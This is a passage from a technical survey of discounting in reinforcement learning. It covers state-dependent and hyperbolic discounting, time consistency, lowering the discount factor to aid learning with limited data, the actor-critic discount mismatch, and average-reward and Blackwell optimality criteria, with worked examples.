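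Suppose the two-loop task continues with probability 0.9 after each step on the left loop but only 0.8 on the right. Always going left is still worth 2.44, but always going right falls from 3.20 to 2 × 0.8^4/(1 − 0.8^5) = 1.22. No single γ gives both 2.44 and 1.22.

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this flexibility part of how a designer specifies a task. Each transition carries its own discount, and a reward's weight is the product of the discounts on all transitions before it:

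r_0 + γ_1 r_1 + γ_1 γ_2 r_2 + …

Here γ_1 is the discount on the transition from step 0 to step 1, γ_2 is the discount on the next transition, and so on. If the discount is 0 on transitions that end an episode and constant on all others, one formula covers both episodic and continuing tasks.

White also wants to separate how the environment behaves from the objective. For instance, when a simulated robot falls, the program may put it back at the start and carry on. A discount of 0 on that transition keeps rewards from the next attempt out of the current return. White limits each discount to between 0 and 1, so it can still be a probability of continuing, whereas Pitis allows multipliers above 1, which make sense only as preferences.

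### When the chance of ending is unknown

The survival argument leads to exponential discounting only if the agent knows the risk. The case where it doesn't is easier to follow in continuous time, where the hazard rate λ is the risk of ending per unit of time. If the hazard is constant, the task is still running at time t with probability e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ), and a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105 per step.

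Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers an agent that does not know λ. The agent should weight each possible hazard by how likely it is. Suppose its belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The chance that a reward at time t arrives is then

∫ from 0 to ∞ of (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

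This curve is a hyperbola, and economists call this weighting hyperbolic discounting. It falls steeply at first and then flattens, because a task that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard. If the agent survives to time t, its estimate of the mean hazard falls from k to k/(1 + kt).

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds a learning algorithm on this result. At k = 1, the weight 1/(1 + t) is the plain average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1, so the hyperbolic value of a policy is the average of its ordinary values at these discount factors. The algorithm estimates values for several discount factors and combines them to approximate the average. Other beliefs about the hazard give other discount curves, which the same method can approximate.

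Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference between two rewards when both are delayed by the same amount. Take k = 1, measure time in days, and compare a reward of 10 with a reward of 15 that comes two days later. If the 10 is available now, it is worth 10 and the 15 is worth 15/3 = 5, so the agent takes the 10. If the 10 is ten days away, it is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and the 15 is worth 15/13 = 1.15, so the agent prefers the 15. An exponential discounter has the same preference in both cases, choosing the 15 if γ is above about 0.816 per day and the 10 if it is below.

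Fedus and colleagues cite evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly hyperbolically. This matters when a program infers rewards from someone's behavior. In their example, a stranger offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but if the dates were 365 and 366 days away, many would wait the extra day.

Sozou's argument justifies a discount rate that falls with delay, but uncertainty about the hazard does not by itself explain why people abandon their plans. Suppose the agent plans to wait for the 15, and ten days pass safely. The mean hazard it expects has now fallen from 1 per day to 1/11. With two more days to wait, the 15 is worth 15/(1 + 2/11) = 12.7, which still beats the 10 on offer, so the agent keeps to its plan. It changes its mind only if it ignores the ten safe days and applies 1/(1 + t) afresh, which the argument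 does not justify and which lowers the value of the 15 to 5.

### Time consistency

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied when a person who reconsiders a plan will keep to it. He distinguished two reasons to weight a future date differently. Someone may care more about champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, and that extra weight stays the same as the date approaches. They may also care less about it because the date is far off, and that reduction shrinks as the date gets closer.

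Only weights that depend on how far away a reward is can make a person abandon an earlier plan. Let d(n) be the weight of a reward n years away. In 1956, a person deciding how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 gives those years weights of d(1) and d(2). In 1957, the weights are d(0) and d(1). The person will keep to the original division if the ratio is unchanged, so that d(2)/d(1) = d(1)/d(0). Applying the same condition to every later pair of years makes all these ratios equal. If γ is the common ratio and d(0) = 1, then d(n) must be γ^n.

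Strotz treated constant discounting as a special case that needed its own explanation, and he did not claim that people discount this way. A person who expects to break a plan can restrict their future choices in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself bound to the mast, or choose the best plan they will actually follow.

In *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extend the analysis by letting the discount curve change with the agent's age. An agent is time consistent if the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same as it gets older. Discounting doesn't have to be exponential to meet this condition. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) lists "power discounting" among their consistent examples. It gives step t, counted from the start of the agent's life, a weight of t^(−β) with β above 1. This doesn't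 conflict with Strotz, because the weights depend on the date, as with the birthday, and not on the delay.

Power discounting makes an agent more patient as it ages. With β = 2, about half the weight remaining at step t lies beyond step 2t, so an agent looks about 100 steps ahead at step 100 and about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. A fixed deadline is also consistent, because each step keeps the same weight, 1 or 0, whatever the current time. A planning window that moves forward with the agent is inconsistent, because its weights depend on delay and drop suddenly from 1 to 0.

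The Bellman equation still works for consistent weights that are not exponential. *A Model-Free Universal AI* divides each return by W_t, the sum of the weights from step t onward, so the value of the next step enters the equation with weight W_(t+1)/W_t. For exponential discounting, this ratio is γ at every step. For power discounting with β = 2, it is 0.39 at step 1, 0.90 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. The paper's convergence results extend only to sequences that shrink faster than exponential ones, so they do not cover power discounting.

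### Who decides what γ is?

For many tasks, the designer can't derive γ from a preference for earlier rewards or from a chance that the task will end. Pardo and colleagues used γ = 0.99 to train simulated robots, one of which could hop for at least a million steps. If 0.99 were that robot's chance of continuing after each step, it would reach step 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts. And no one has a considered preference for a hop now over a hop a hundred steps later. Designers often choose a value of γ because others have used it or because it works. Fedus and colleagues note that some recent work openly treats γ as a hyperparameter, a setting that programmers adjust to improve learning.

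Even someone with real preferences about time would find it hard to state them as a discount factor. Few people could say whether a γ of 0.990 or 0.991 describes what they want, yet Pitis calculates that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%.

Defenders of this view can answer that leaving out γ still requires a choice about how to weigh present reward against future reward. An undiscounted sum with a deadline gives every reward full weight up to the deadline and none afterwards. Average reward gives no weight to any finite stretch of an endless task, so an agent that maximizes it may give up a thousand steps of reward for the smallest permanent improvement.

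This answer is right about objectives in general, but it doesn't follow that the weights must be exponential, or that 0.99 is the right discount factor for a hopping robot. For a loan with a known interest rate or a machine with a known failure rate, γ can be measured, and an objective with a different γ would define a different problem. The designer of the hopping robot has no such value to measure, and would probably be happy to switch from 0.99 to 0.95 if that made the robot hop better.

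## The view that discounting is a tool for learning

A designer who would change the discount factor γ just to make a robot hop better is treating γ as a setting of the learning algorithm, like the size of each update. On this view, the task already has a score, either an undiscounted total or a return with γ close to 1. The designer trains with a lower γ because the resulting policy gets a higher score.

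This view requires two discount factors. The designer uses the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, to compute a policy's final score, and it equals 1 if that score is an undiscounted total. The algorithm uses the training discount factor, γ, during learning.

One reason to lower γ is to compute a policy faster. Value iteration needs about a tenth as many updates at 0.9 as at 0.99, but the resulting policy is usually worse. A more surprising claim is that when data is limited, a lower γ can give a better policy even with unlimited computing time.

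### Why limited data can favor a shorter horizon

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) considers a program that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then computes the best policy as if the estimates were correct. The program plans with discount factor γ, but the policy's value is measured in the real task with γ_eval. The planning loss is the largest gap, across all states, between the best achievable value and this policy's value.

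They attribute the harm a long horizon can do to overfitting. Suppose the rewards are known and the transition probabilities could be anything. At γ = 0, if there are no ties, the only policy that can be optimal is to take the highest immediate reward in every state. In the café, the barista would always serve. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies that always take the same action in the same state, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. The more policies the program can end up with, the more likely one of them is to look best only because of chance patterns in the data.

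Raising γ never removes a policy from this set. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5. If we slow the task down so that each step has a 0.889 probability of leaving the state unchanged, every policy's value at γ = 0.9 is five times its value in the original task at γ = 0.5, so the same policy is still optimal.

Let Π be the set of policies that can be optimal at γ, and let |S|, |A| and |Π| be the numbers of states, actions and such policies. If the program has n samples of every action in every state, and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planning loss is at most

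(γ_eval − γ)R_max/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √( log(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n) )

The first term is a bias, the possible loss from planning with γ instead of γ_eval. Changing the discount factor from γ to γ_eval raises the weight of a reward at step t by γ_eval^t − γ^t, and over all steps these differences add up to 1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ). The bias term is R_max times this sum, which is the difference between the two effective horizons, and it is zero when γ = γ_eval.

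The second term is the estimation error. It contains 1/(1 − γ) twice, once because values can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ) and once because an error in the transition probabilities affects every later step. The factor of 2 appears because the program can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses. The logarithm grows with the number of policies that could be optimal, and the whole term shrinks as 1/√n.

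Raising γ reduces the bias but increases the estimation error, so the bound is often lowest at a γ below γ_eval. With more data, the estimation error matters less and the best γ increases. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound for a program that must also estimate the rewards from data.

### How loose the bound is

The bound has the right direction but is too loose to be of much numerical use. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the bias term is 0.09 R_max/(0.01 × 0.1) = 90 R_max, and no policy's value can exceed 100 R_max. With ten states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies counted, the program would need about 2,700 samples of each action in each state to bring the total below 100 R_max. It would need about 10,900 before γ = 0.9 gave the lowest bound, which would still be 95 R_max.

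The bias term is loose because it measures how much values change with γ, but a planner loses reward only if it chooses a different action. In the two-loop task, R_max is 2, so for γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 the bias term is 180. The actual loss is zero, because going right is best at both discount factors. At γ = 0.8 the agent goes left and loses 39.20 − 20.40 = 18.80, compared with a bias term of 190.

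Later work gives tighter bounds by using more information about the task. In 2016, Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked at planners with an accurate model, for which the bias is the only loss. Two properties of the task appear in their bound. The first, κ, is the largest difference between the optimal values of two states at γ. The second, d, measures how much the choice of action can affect the next state, from 0 for no effect to 1 for entirely different next states. The loss is at most

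dκ(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ_eval(1 − d)))

If d = 0, actions have no effect on the future, so a planner can ignore the future without loss. The formula equals the 2015 bias term when d = 1 and κ takes its largest possible value, R_max/(1 − γ). In the two-loop task at γ = 0.8, d is 1 and κ is 2.58, so the bound falls from 190 to 49.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, tighten the bound further by calculating d only from states where planning with γ and planning with γ_eval lead to different actions. The two-loop task has no such states at γ = 0.9, so the bound on the bias is correctly zero. They also bound the estimation error in similar terms. Their total bound is lower than the 2015 bound if the estimated model is accurate enough. But calculating it requires the true transition probabilities, which the program doesn't have, so nobody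 can use the formula to choose γ directly.

### What happened when researchers shortened the horizon

Jiang and colleagues tested their prediction on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states and two actions, at γ_eval = 0.99. For each task they created data sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories, each ten steps long, and planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.65. Even 50 trajectories provide only about 25 samples per state-action pair, and with so few samples the bound is lowest at γ = 0, which is more shortsighted than what worked best in the experiments.

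The same pattern appeared with UCT, a planner that simulates possible futures. UCT had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of trajectories. It earned the most reward when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest cross-validation as a practical way to choose γ. For each candidate γ, the program plans on two-thirds of the data and estimates the resulting policy's value at γ_eval on the remaining third. It repeats this with each third held out in turn, then keeps the γ with the highest average value. In their random tasks, this method came close to the performance of the best fixed γ at every data size. They warn that the value estimates can be biased when the held-out data set is small.

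These random tasks favor short horizons. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, so an action has little influence on where the agent is a few steps later, and ignoring the distant future does little harm. In the two-loop task, by contrast, planning with γ below 0.841 gives the wrong action no matter how much data the program has.

Longer planning horizons are safer when the program has better information about the task. *POMRL* (2022) reports that the best horizon gets longer when the program has more data or gives more weight to accurate prior knowledge of the transition probabilities.

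Conversely, an agent that can't observe the full state may benefit less from a long horizon. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random ten-state tasks and made some of the states look identical to the agent. When the agent could distinguish fewer states, the optimal policy stopped changing at a lower discount factor γ, and raising γ further had no effect on it. When all ten states looked the same, planning with γ = 0 was optimal.

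They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, using five values of the discount factor γ from 0 to 0.98. With accurate sensors, 0.98 gave the highest undiscounted score. With moderately noisy sensors, a lower γ could score higher, and with very noisy sensors, PPO failed to learn at any γ.

### Lowering γ as a penalty on values

A lower γ also helps programs that learn values without estimating transition probabilities. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the program keeps an estimated value v(s) for each state. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, it changes v(s) in proportion to the TD error, r + γv(s′) − v(s). Lowering the discount factor from γ_eval to γ subtracts (γ_eval − γ)v(s′) from this error.

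In the café, suppose the estimated value of a clean machine is 27.59 and an hour of serving leaves the machine clean. The TD error is 4 + 0.99 × 27.59 − 27.59 = 3.72 at γ_eval = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 it is 1.24, which is smaller by 0.09 × 27.59 = 2.48. A lower γ reduces the TD error more when the estimated value is larger, which keeps the estimate lower.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into an exact equivalence. The TD error at γ can be rewritten as

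r + γv(s′) − v(s) = (γ/γ_eval) × { (γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval v(s′) − v(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)v(s) }

Inside the braces, the first three terms are the TD error at γ_eval with larger rewards. The last term is the one the program would add if it also minimized a penalty λv(s)², with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ). The factor in front makes each update smaller. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore has the same effect as keeping γ at 0.99, multiplying rewards by 1.1 and the update size by 0.91, and adding a penalty with λ = 0.05. Lowering γ to 0.5 would make λ 0.49.

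Statisticians call such a penalty regularization. It makes estimates less sensitive to chance patterns in the data but adds a systematic error, so it should help most when data are scarce. Amit and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids by measuring how far the estimated values were from the true values at γ_eval = 0.99. A lower γ clearly reduced the error for small data sets. An ordinary penalty on the size of the estimates, with γ left at 0.99, worked about as well.

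Lowering γ also helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the grid. With slow movement, two short trajectories give little information about the whole grid, so the estimates need more regularization. Amit and colleagues cite an earlier result by Sham Kakade that lowering γ introduces less bias when the state changes quickly. Fast movement therefore reduces both the harm from a low γ and the need for one.

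Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm that uses neural networks, on at most 200,000 steps of data, and scored the final policies by undiscounted reward. With all 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 worked best, and with fewer steps lower values were usually better. An ordinary penalty on the network's weights helped more than a lower γ on some robots and less on others. Since neither method was consistently better, they recommend trying several discount factors for each task and amount of data.

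### Different discount factors for different states

The penalty doesn't affect all states equally. If the program keeps a separate estimate for each state, it applies the penalty only when it visits that state, so it penalizes rarely visited states least, even though their estimates are the least reliable. A related problem arises in programs that estimate transition probabilities, where lowering γ everywhere can amount to starting with stronger assumptions about some transitions than about others (Sarah Rathnam and colleagues, 2024, cited in *AdaGamma* by Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

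Wang and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to choose a discount factor between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. These discounts serve only to improve learning, whereas the state-dependent discounts of White and Pitis are part of the objective.

If this network is trained to minimize the squared TD error, it can reduce the error by lowering γ, which makes the error depend less on uncertain later values. In a simulated navigation task, this training produced a discount of about 0.911 in nearly every state. Wang and colleagues instead adjust each state's γ until r + γv(s′) matches a return calculated over several steps with a separate reference discount. With their method, the discount averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states. The score improved only slightly, from about 26.4 to 27.2.

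If the value estimates were exactly right for the reference discount, and all data came from the current policy, the reference discount would be the best choice in every state. So the differences between states' learned discounts must come from errors in the value estimates or from data collected under older policies. That fits the idea of γ as a learning tool, but it means that a state's learned discount is weak evidence of how much its future matters.

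Wang and colleagues used the SAC algorithm to compare their method with a fixed γ of 0.99. Their method raised the average score from 5,371 to 6,908 on a simulated humanoid and from 3,101 to 4,130 on a four-legged robot. The second gain is less certain because the standard deviations across five runs were 748 and 1,155. Fixing γ at the average learned value did worse than letting it vary, which suggests that the improvement did not come just from finding a better constant.

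They also tested the method for four weeks on about a million users of JD Logistics, which belongs to JD.com, where several of the researchers work. The programs chose which discount coupons to recommend. The one with learned discount factors brought in more orders per user than standard SAC, with almost the same overall coupon subsidy.

### The weight that most programs leave out

Many widely used algorithms have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates its value. To raise the discounted return from the start of an episode, the program should adjust the actor's parameters in the direction of the gradient:

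Σ from t = 0 to ∞ of γ^t E[ q(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability of the chosen action, ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction that makes this action more likely, and q(s_t, a_t) is its discounted value from step t onward. The weight is γ^t because a gain at step t adds only γ^t times as much to the return from the start as the same gain at step 0. At γ = 0.99, the weight at step 500 is 0.0066.

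Most programs discount the critic but leave out γ^t in the actor. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) lists several popular packages that do this, including OpenAI Baselines and RLlib. Leaving it out is practical because the weights γ^t over a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99 add up to only about 100, and an actor that used them would learn almost nothing from the second half.

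Leaving out the weight would be a mistake if γ were part of the task, but it could be harmless if γ is a tool for learning. In that case, we need to know what the program is maximizing instead. According to Zhang and colleagues, Philip Thomas showed in 2014 that the update follows the gradient of average reward if the policy has no effect on which states the agent visits. That assumption rules out most interesting tasks. Chris Nota and Thomas proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020) that without this assumption, the update is not the gradient of any fixed function.

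A task with two states shows why. In state A, the program moves to state B with probability p, and otherwise collects c and stops. In B, it collects 1 with probability q and otherwise nothing. The expected discounted return is (1 − p)c + γpq. Its slope is γq − c with respect to p and γp with respect to q. Leaving out the weight changes the slope with respect to q from γp to p.

For any smooth function of p and q, the p-slope changes with q at the same rate as the q-slope changes with p. Both rates are γ with the weight, but without it they are γ and 1, so no smooth function has these slopes unless γ = 1.

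In this example the missing weight does no harm, because q still moves in the right direction, only faster. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Romain Laroche and Remi Tachet that programs without the weight can still reach the optimal policy if they store a separate choice for each state and know the true values. Omitting the weight can do harm when one parameter affects the choice in several states, as in a neural network.

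Suppose a program can't distinguish step 0 from step 500, so it must either press a button at both steps or at neither. Pressing it at step 0 gives a reward of 1. Pressing it at step 500 gives an immediate reward of −2 and a reward of 3 a thousand steps later. At γ = 0.99, pressing the button has a discounted return of about 0.99 and an undiscounted return of 2. Without the weight, step 0 contributes 1 to the update and step 500 contributes about −2, because the critic discounts the later reward of 3 to almost nothing. The program therefore learns not to press the button, and both its discounted and undiscounted returns are 0. Nota and Thomas also give a counterexample in which the resulting policy performs poorly both with and without discounting.

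Even so, programs that leave out the weight often work well. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on six simulated robots and measured undiscounted reward. They left the weight out of the actor, varied the critic's discount factor from 0.95 to 1, and found that the best value was always below 1. This is partly because a discounted return varies less from one episode to the next. But a lower γ still helped when they trained the critic on one step at a time, where this variation matters much less.

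They argue that it is also harder to train a neural network to learn useful internal features for a long horizon. To test this, they trained PPO with critics that predict undiscounted reward over the next H steps. When a critic learned only the horizons up to H, the best H was usually below 1,024, even though episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. When the critic always learned all 1,024 horizons and PPO used only the prediction for H, an H of 1,024 was nearly always among the best. The shorter horizon had apparently helped by making the network easier to train.

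Zhang and colleagues then measured discounted return, for which including the weight is theoretically correct. They tested two robots with six discount factors each, for a total of 12 tasks. PPO without the weight did better in 8 of them. In all 8, the weighted version improved when later steps could help train the network's shared layers without directly changing the policy. This suggests that data from later steps were valuable mainly for learning general features of the task.

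That benefit depends on later steps resembling earlier ones. In another set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward once γ^t fell below 0.05, so behavior that was good early in an episode became bad later. PPO without the weight then did much worse than the weighted version in 10 of the 12 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran a simplified version of PPO without the usual averaging method, so the counts may differ for standard PPO. Researchers still commonly train with a discount and score without one, as Lefebvre and Durand did in their 2025 pole-balancing experiment.

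### Adding a discount to a task with a deadline

Guo, Hu and Zhang, in *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), study the effect of adding a discount during training to a task that has a deadline but no discount. They set γ = 1 − H^(−σ), where H is the number of steps in the task and σ is between 0 and 1, so the effective horizon is H^σ. For example, H = 10,000 and σ = ½ give γ = 0.99 and an effective horizon of 100 steps.

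They then bound how far the average reward per step can remain below the best possible after very long training. If the actor leaves out γ^t, the main part of the bound shrinks in proportion to H^(−σ/2). If the actor includes it, the bound shrinks faster, in proportion to H^(−σ). In the example, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01, before multiplying by task-dependent constants. The learned policy also does not depend on the time remaining, but the resulting loss per step shrinks in proportion to 1/H.

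The proof relies on the starting state soon having little effect on where the agent is. The agent's average reward per step over a long enough period is then nearly the same with a deadline, with a discount, or with neither. To ensure this, Guo and colleagues assume that under every policy with a fixed action in each state, the agent eventually visits all states and doesn't return to them in a fixed cycle.

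The two-loop task violates both conditions, because an agent that always goes left never enters the right-hand loop and returns to the choice every five steps. With H = 25 and σ = ½, the formula gives γ = 0.8, so an agent that optimizes the discounted return goes left and collects 5 instead of 10.

Guo and colleagues' bounds support including γ^t, but PPO usually did better without it in Zhang and colleagues' unmodified tasks. The two results concern different situations. Guo and colleagues analyze undiscounted reward after very long training, for a policy that stores separate probabilities for each state. Such a policy has no shared layers, so it can't gain from later steps as Zhang and colleagues' neural networks did. Guo and colleagues leave extending their analysis to PPO for future work.

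## The view that endless tasks should be judged by average reward

A task with a last step can be scored by its undiscounted total, but in an endless task that total usually grows without limit. Some researchers therefore score endless tasks by average reward, the long-run reward per step:

r̄ = lim as n → ∞ of (1/n) × E[ Σ from t = 0 to n − 1 of r_t ]

In the café, a barista who serves when the machine is clean and descales when it is clogged has a clean machine two-thirds of the time. The average reward is therefore r̄ = ⅔ × 4 ≈ 2.67 per hour. This average gives near and distant rewards equal weight, so nobody has to choose a discount factor.

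Dewanto and Gallagher report in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) that Howard studied the average-reward criterion in 1960. Naik and colleagues credit Schwartz (1993) with the first reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes average reward, and Mahadevan reviewed variants of it in 1996. In their 2019 paper, Naik and colleagues argue that discounting fails to define a best policy in large endless tasks.

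### Why discounting may leave no best policy

A policy is usually defined as optimal at a given γ if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Comparing policies state by state gives only a partial order. If one policy is better in some states and a second is better in others, neither ranks above the other.

This causes no trouble when a program can store a separate choice for every state, because some policy is then best in all states at once. Large tasks have too many states for that, so a program has to use a model with fewer parameters, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. The policy that is best everywhere is usually not among them, and different policies among them may be best in different states.

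Suppose the barista can't tell whether the machine is clogged, so each hour they serve with the same probability p and otherwise descale. At γ = 0.9, the value of a clean machine is highest at p ≈ 0.77 and the value of a clogged one at p ≈ 0.70.

| Probability of serving | Value from clean | Value from clogged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18.34 | 15.28 |
| 0.77 | 18.55 | 15.02 |

No value of p is best from both states, so the best policy for this barista is undefined until someone decides how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues conclude that discounted reinforcement learning, as usually formulated for endless tasks, lacks what an optimization problem needs, a function that gives every candidate a single number.

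### Which states should count

One remedy is to average the values over the states in which the task starts, which gives every policy a single score. If the café opens with a clean machine, p ≈ 0.77 has the highest score. The policy gradient with the weight γ^t, described in the previous section, follows the slope of this kind of score. Discounting can therefore define an optimization problem, even with a limited model.

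Naik and colleagues consider this remedy and reject it because it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life. An agent that runs for years may never return to its starting states. This objection is reasonable for lifelong tasks such as controlling the temperature of a data center, but it is weaker if the owner prefers early rewards or the task may end at any time. Someone could also choose other fixed weights for the states, but would have to give them to the agent as extra information.

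Their preferred weights are the shares of time that the policy itself spends in each state. Let d(s) be the long-run share of steps spent in state s. Then

Σ over s of d(s) V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ)

Suppose we draw the first state at random with probabilities d(s), the long-run proportion of time the policy spends in each state. The next state then has the same probabilities, and so does every state after it. The expected reward is therefore r̄ at every step, and the expected discounted sum is r̄ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1 − γ).

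The left-hand loop of the two-loop task pays 1 every five steps, so its average reward is 0.2. At γ = 0.5, the average value should therefore be 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The five values, in order round the loop from the choice, are 1.032, 0.065, 0.129, 0.258 and 0.516, and their average is 0.4.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) doesn't depend on the policy, so this score ranks policies by average reward for any γ. The identity also holds for other discount weights with a finite sum, but not for the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), whose sum is infinite.

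Not every discounted algorithm maximizes average reward. Q-learning and similar algorithms are greedy, so they take the current state as given and choose the action with the highest value there. In the two-loop task at γ = 0.5, a greedy agent goes left, yet the average value over the states visited is 0.8 for always going right and 0.4 for always going left. The right-hand loop has the higher average because it includes states close to the reward of 2, which the agent can reach only by taking the lower-valued action at the choice. An algorithm that maximized this average directly could use any γ as a tuning setting.

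### Blackwell optimality and the critical discount factor

Another approach is to keep the greedy algorithm and raise γ until it finds a policy with the highest average reward. Blackwell's work of 1962 explains why this can succeed. If a policy has the same average reward from every starting state, its discounted value splits into three parts:

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + b(s) + e(s)

The bias b(s) is the total amount by which rewards from state s exceed or fall short of the average before the effect of the starting state fades. The error e(s) goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For the café's usual policy at γ = 0.9, the value is 26.67 + 0.89 + 0.03 = 27.59 for a clean machine and 26.67 − 1.78 − 0.06 = 24.83 for a clogged one. As γ approaches 1, r̄/(1 − γ) grows without limit while the bias stays the same, so a policy with a higher average reward eventually has a higher discounted value.

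A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1, therefore also maximizes average reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof that one exists. A policy's value in a state solves a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies are therefore equal either at every γ or at only finitely many. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that take a fixed action in each state, so their ranking stays the same above some γ less than 1.

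The critical discount factor is the point beyond which γ is close enough to 1. Researchers have often defined it as the lowest γ from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this is too low, using a task with one choice among three actions:

- The first action earns 1 at once, so its value is always 1.
- The second earns 6 after one step and −8 after two, so its value is 6γ − 8γ².
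- The third earns 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two, so its value is (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

The first action is optimal at every γ from ½ upwards. At γ = ¾ the third action also has a value of 1, so an algorithm that solves the task at ¾ may return it, even though it is worse than the first at every higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which is ¾ here. They also prove that which of two policies is better can change any number of times as γ rises. So a policy that is best at several values of γ may not stay best as γ rises further.

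The threshold depends on the task. It is about 0.841 in the two-loop task and 2/7 (about 0.286) in the café, where always serving is better below that point. Calculating it requires the transition probabilities, which a learning program usually doesn't have.

Grand-Clément and Petrik give an upper bound for any task whose rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m. If S is the number of states and no reward exceeds R/m in absolute value, the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

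η = 1/(2N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S × R × m^(2S) × 4^S

For the café, S = 2, m = 2 and R = 8, so η is about 2 × 10^(−14). The bound guarantees the right policy only at an effective horizon of nearly six billion years, although any γ above 0.286 gives the right policy. The bound is still useful in theory, because linear programming can solve a fully known task at the γ the bound requires in time polynomial in the size of the task's description.

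A learning program has no such shortcut. Naik and colleagues point out that it would have to raise γ towards 1 to be safe, and most algorithms that learn discounted values become unstable there. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, faced this problem with programs that set prices. If a program changes its price every half hour, γ = 0.99 gives profit a year away a weight of about 10^(−77). Giving that profit a more plausible weight of 0.95 would require γ ≈ 0.999997, so Frick trained the programs to maximize average profit instead.

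### What average reward ignores

Because average reward gives no weight to any finite stretch of a task, good and bad policies can tie. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, all three actions lead to a state that pays nothing forever, so each has an average reward of 0. The criterion is indifferent between the first action, with an undiscounted total of 1, and the second, with a total of −2. (Their paper says that the third action is not average-optimal, which doesn't fit this example.)

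Stricter criteria can break such ties. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of these criteria that Veinott introduced in 1969. The first is average reward, the second compares the bias of policies with equal average reward, and later ones use further terms of the expansion. With enough terms, the criterion is equivalent to Blackwell optimality, which selects the first action here.

But under these criteria, early rewards matter only when average rewards are equal. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step, while another earns nothing for 1,000 steps and 1.001 per step afterwards. The second has the higher average reward and is also Blackwell-optimal, but its total doesn't catch up with the first's until step 1,001,000. If each step is an hour, that takes 114 years. A discounting agent would choose the second policy only if γ were above about 0.999999. Naik and colleagues write that average-reward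 algorithms "automatically make decisions at the appropriate time horizon", but here the horizon is appropriate only if the task will last more than a century.

### Which states the agent can reach

The long-run average can also depend on a single irreversible mistake. If a hopping robot can't stand up after a fall, one fall determines its long-run average reward, however well it hopped before. A learner has to try actions before it knows what they do, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result in such a task. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) left this robot out of their tests without restarts and widened the range of a four-legged robot's joints so that it could recover after flipping over.

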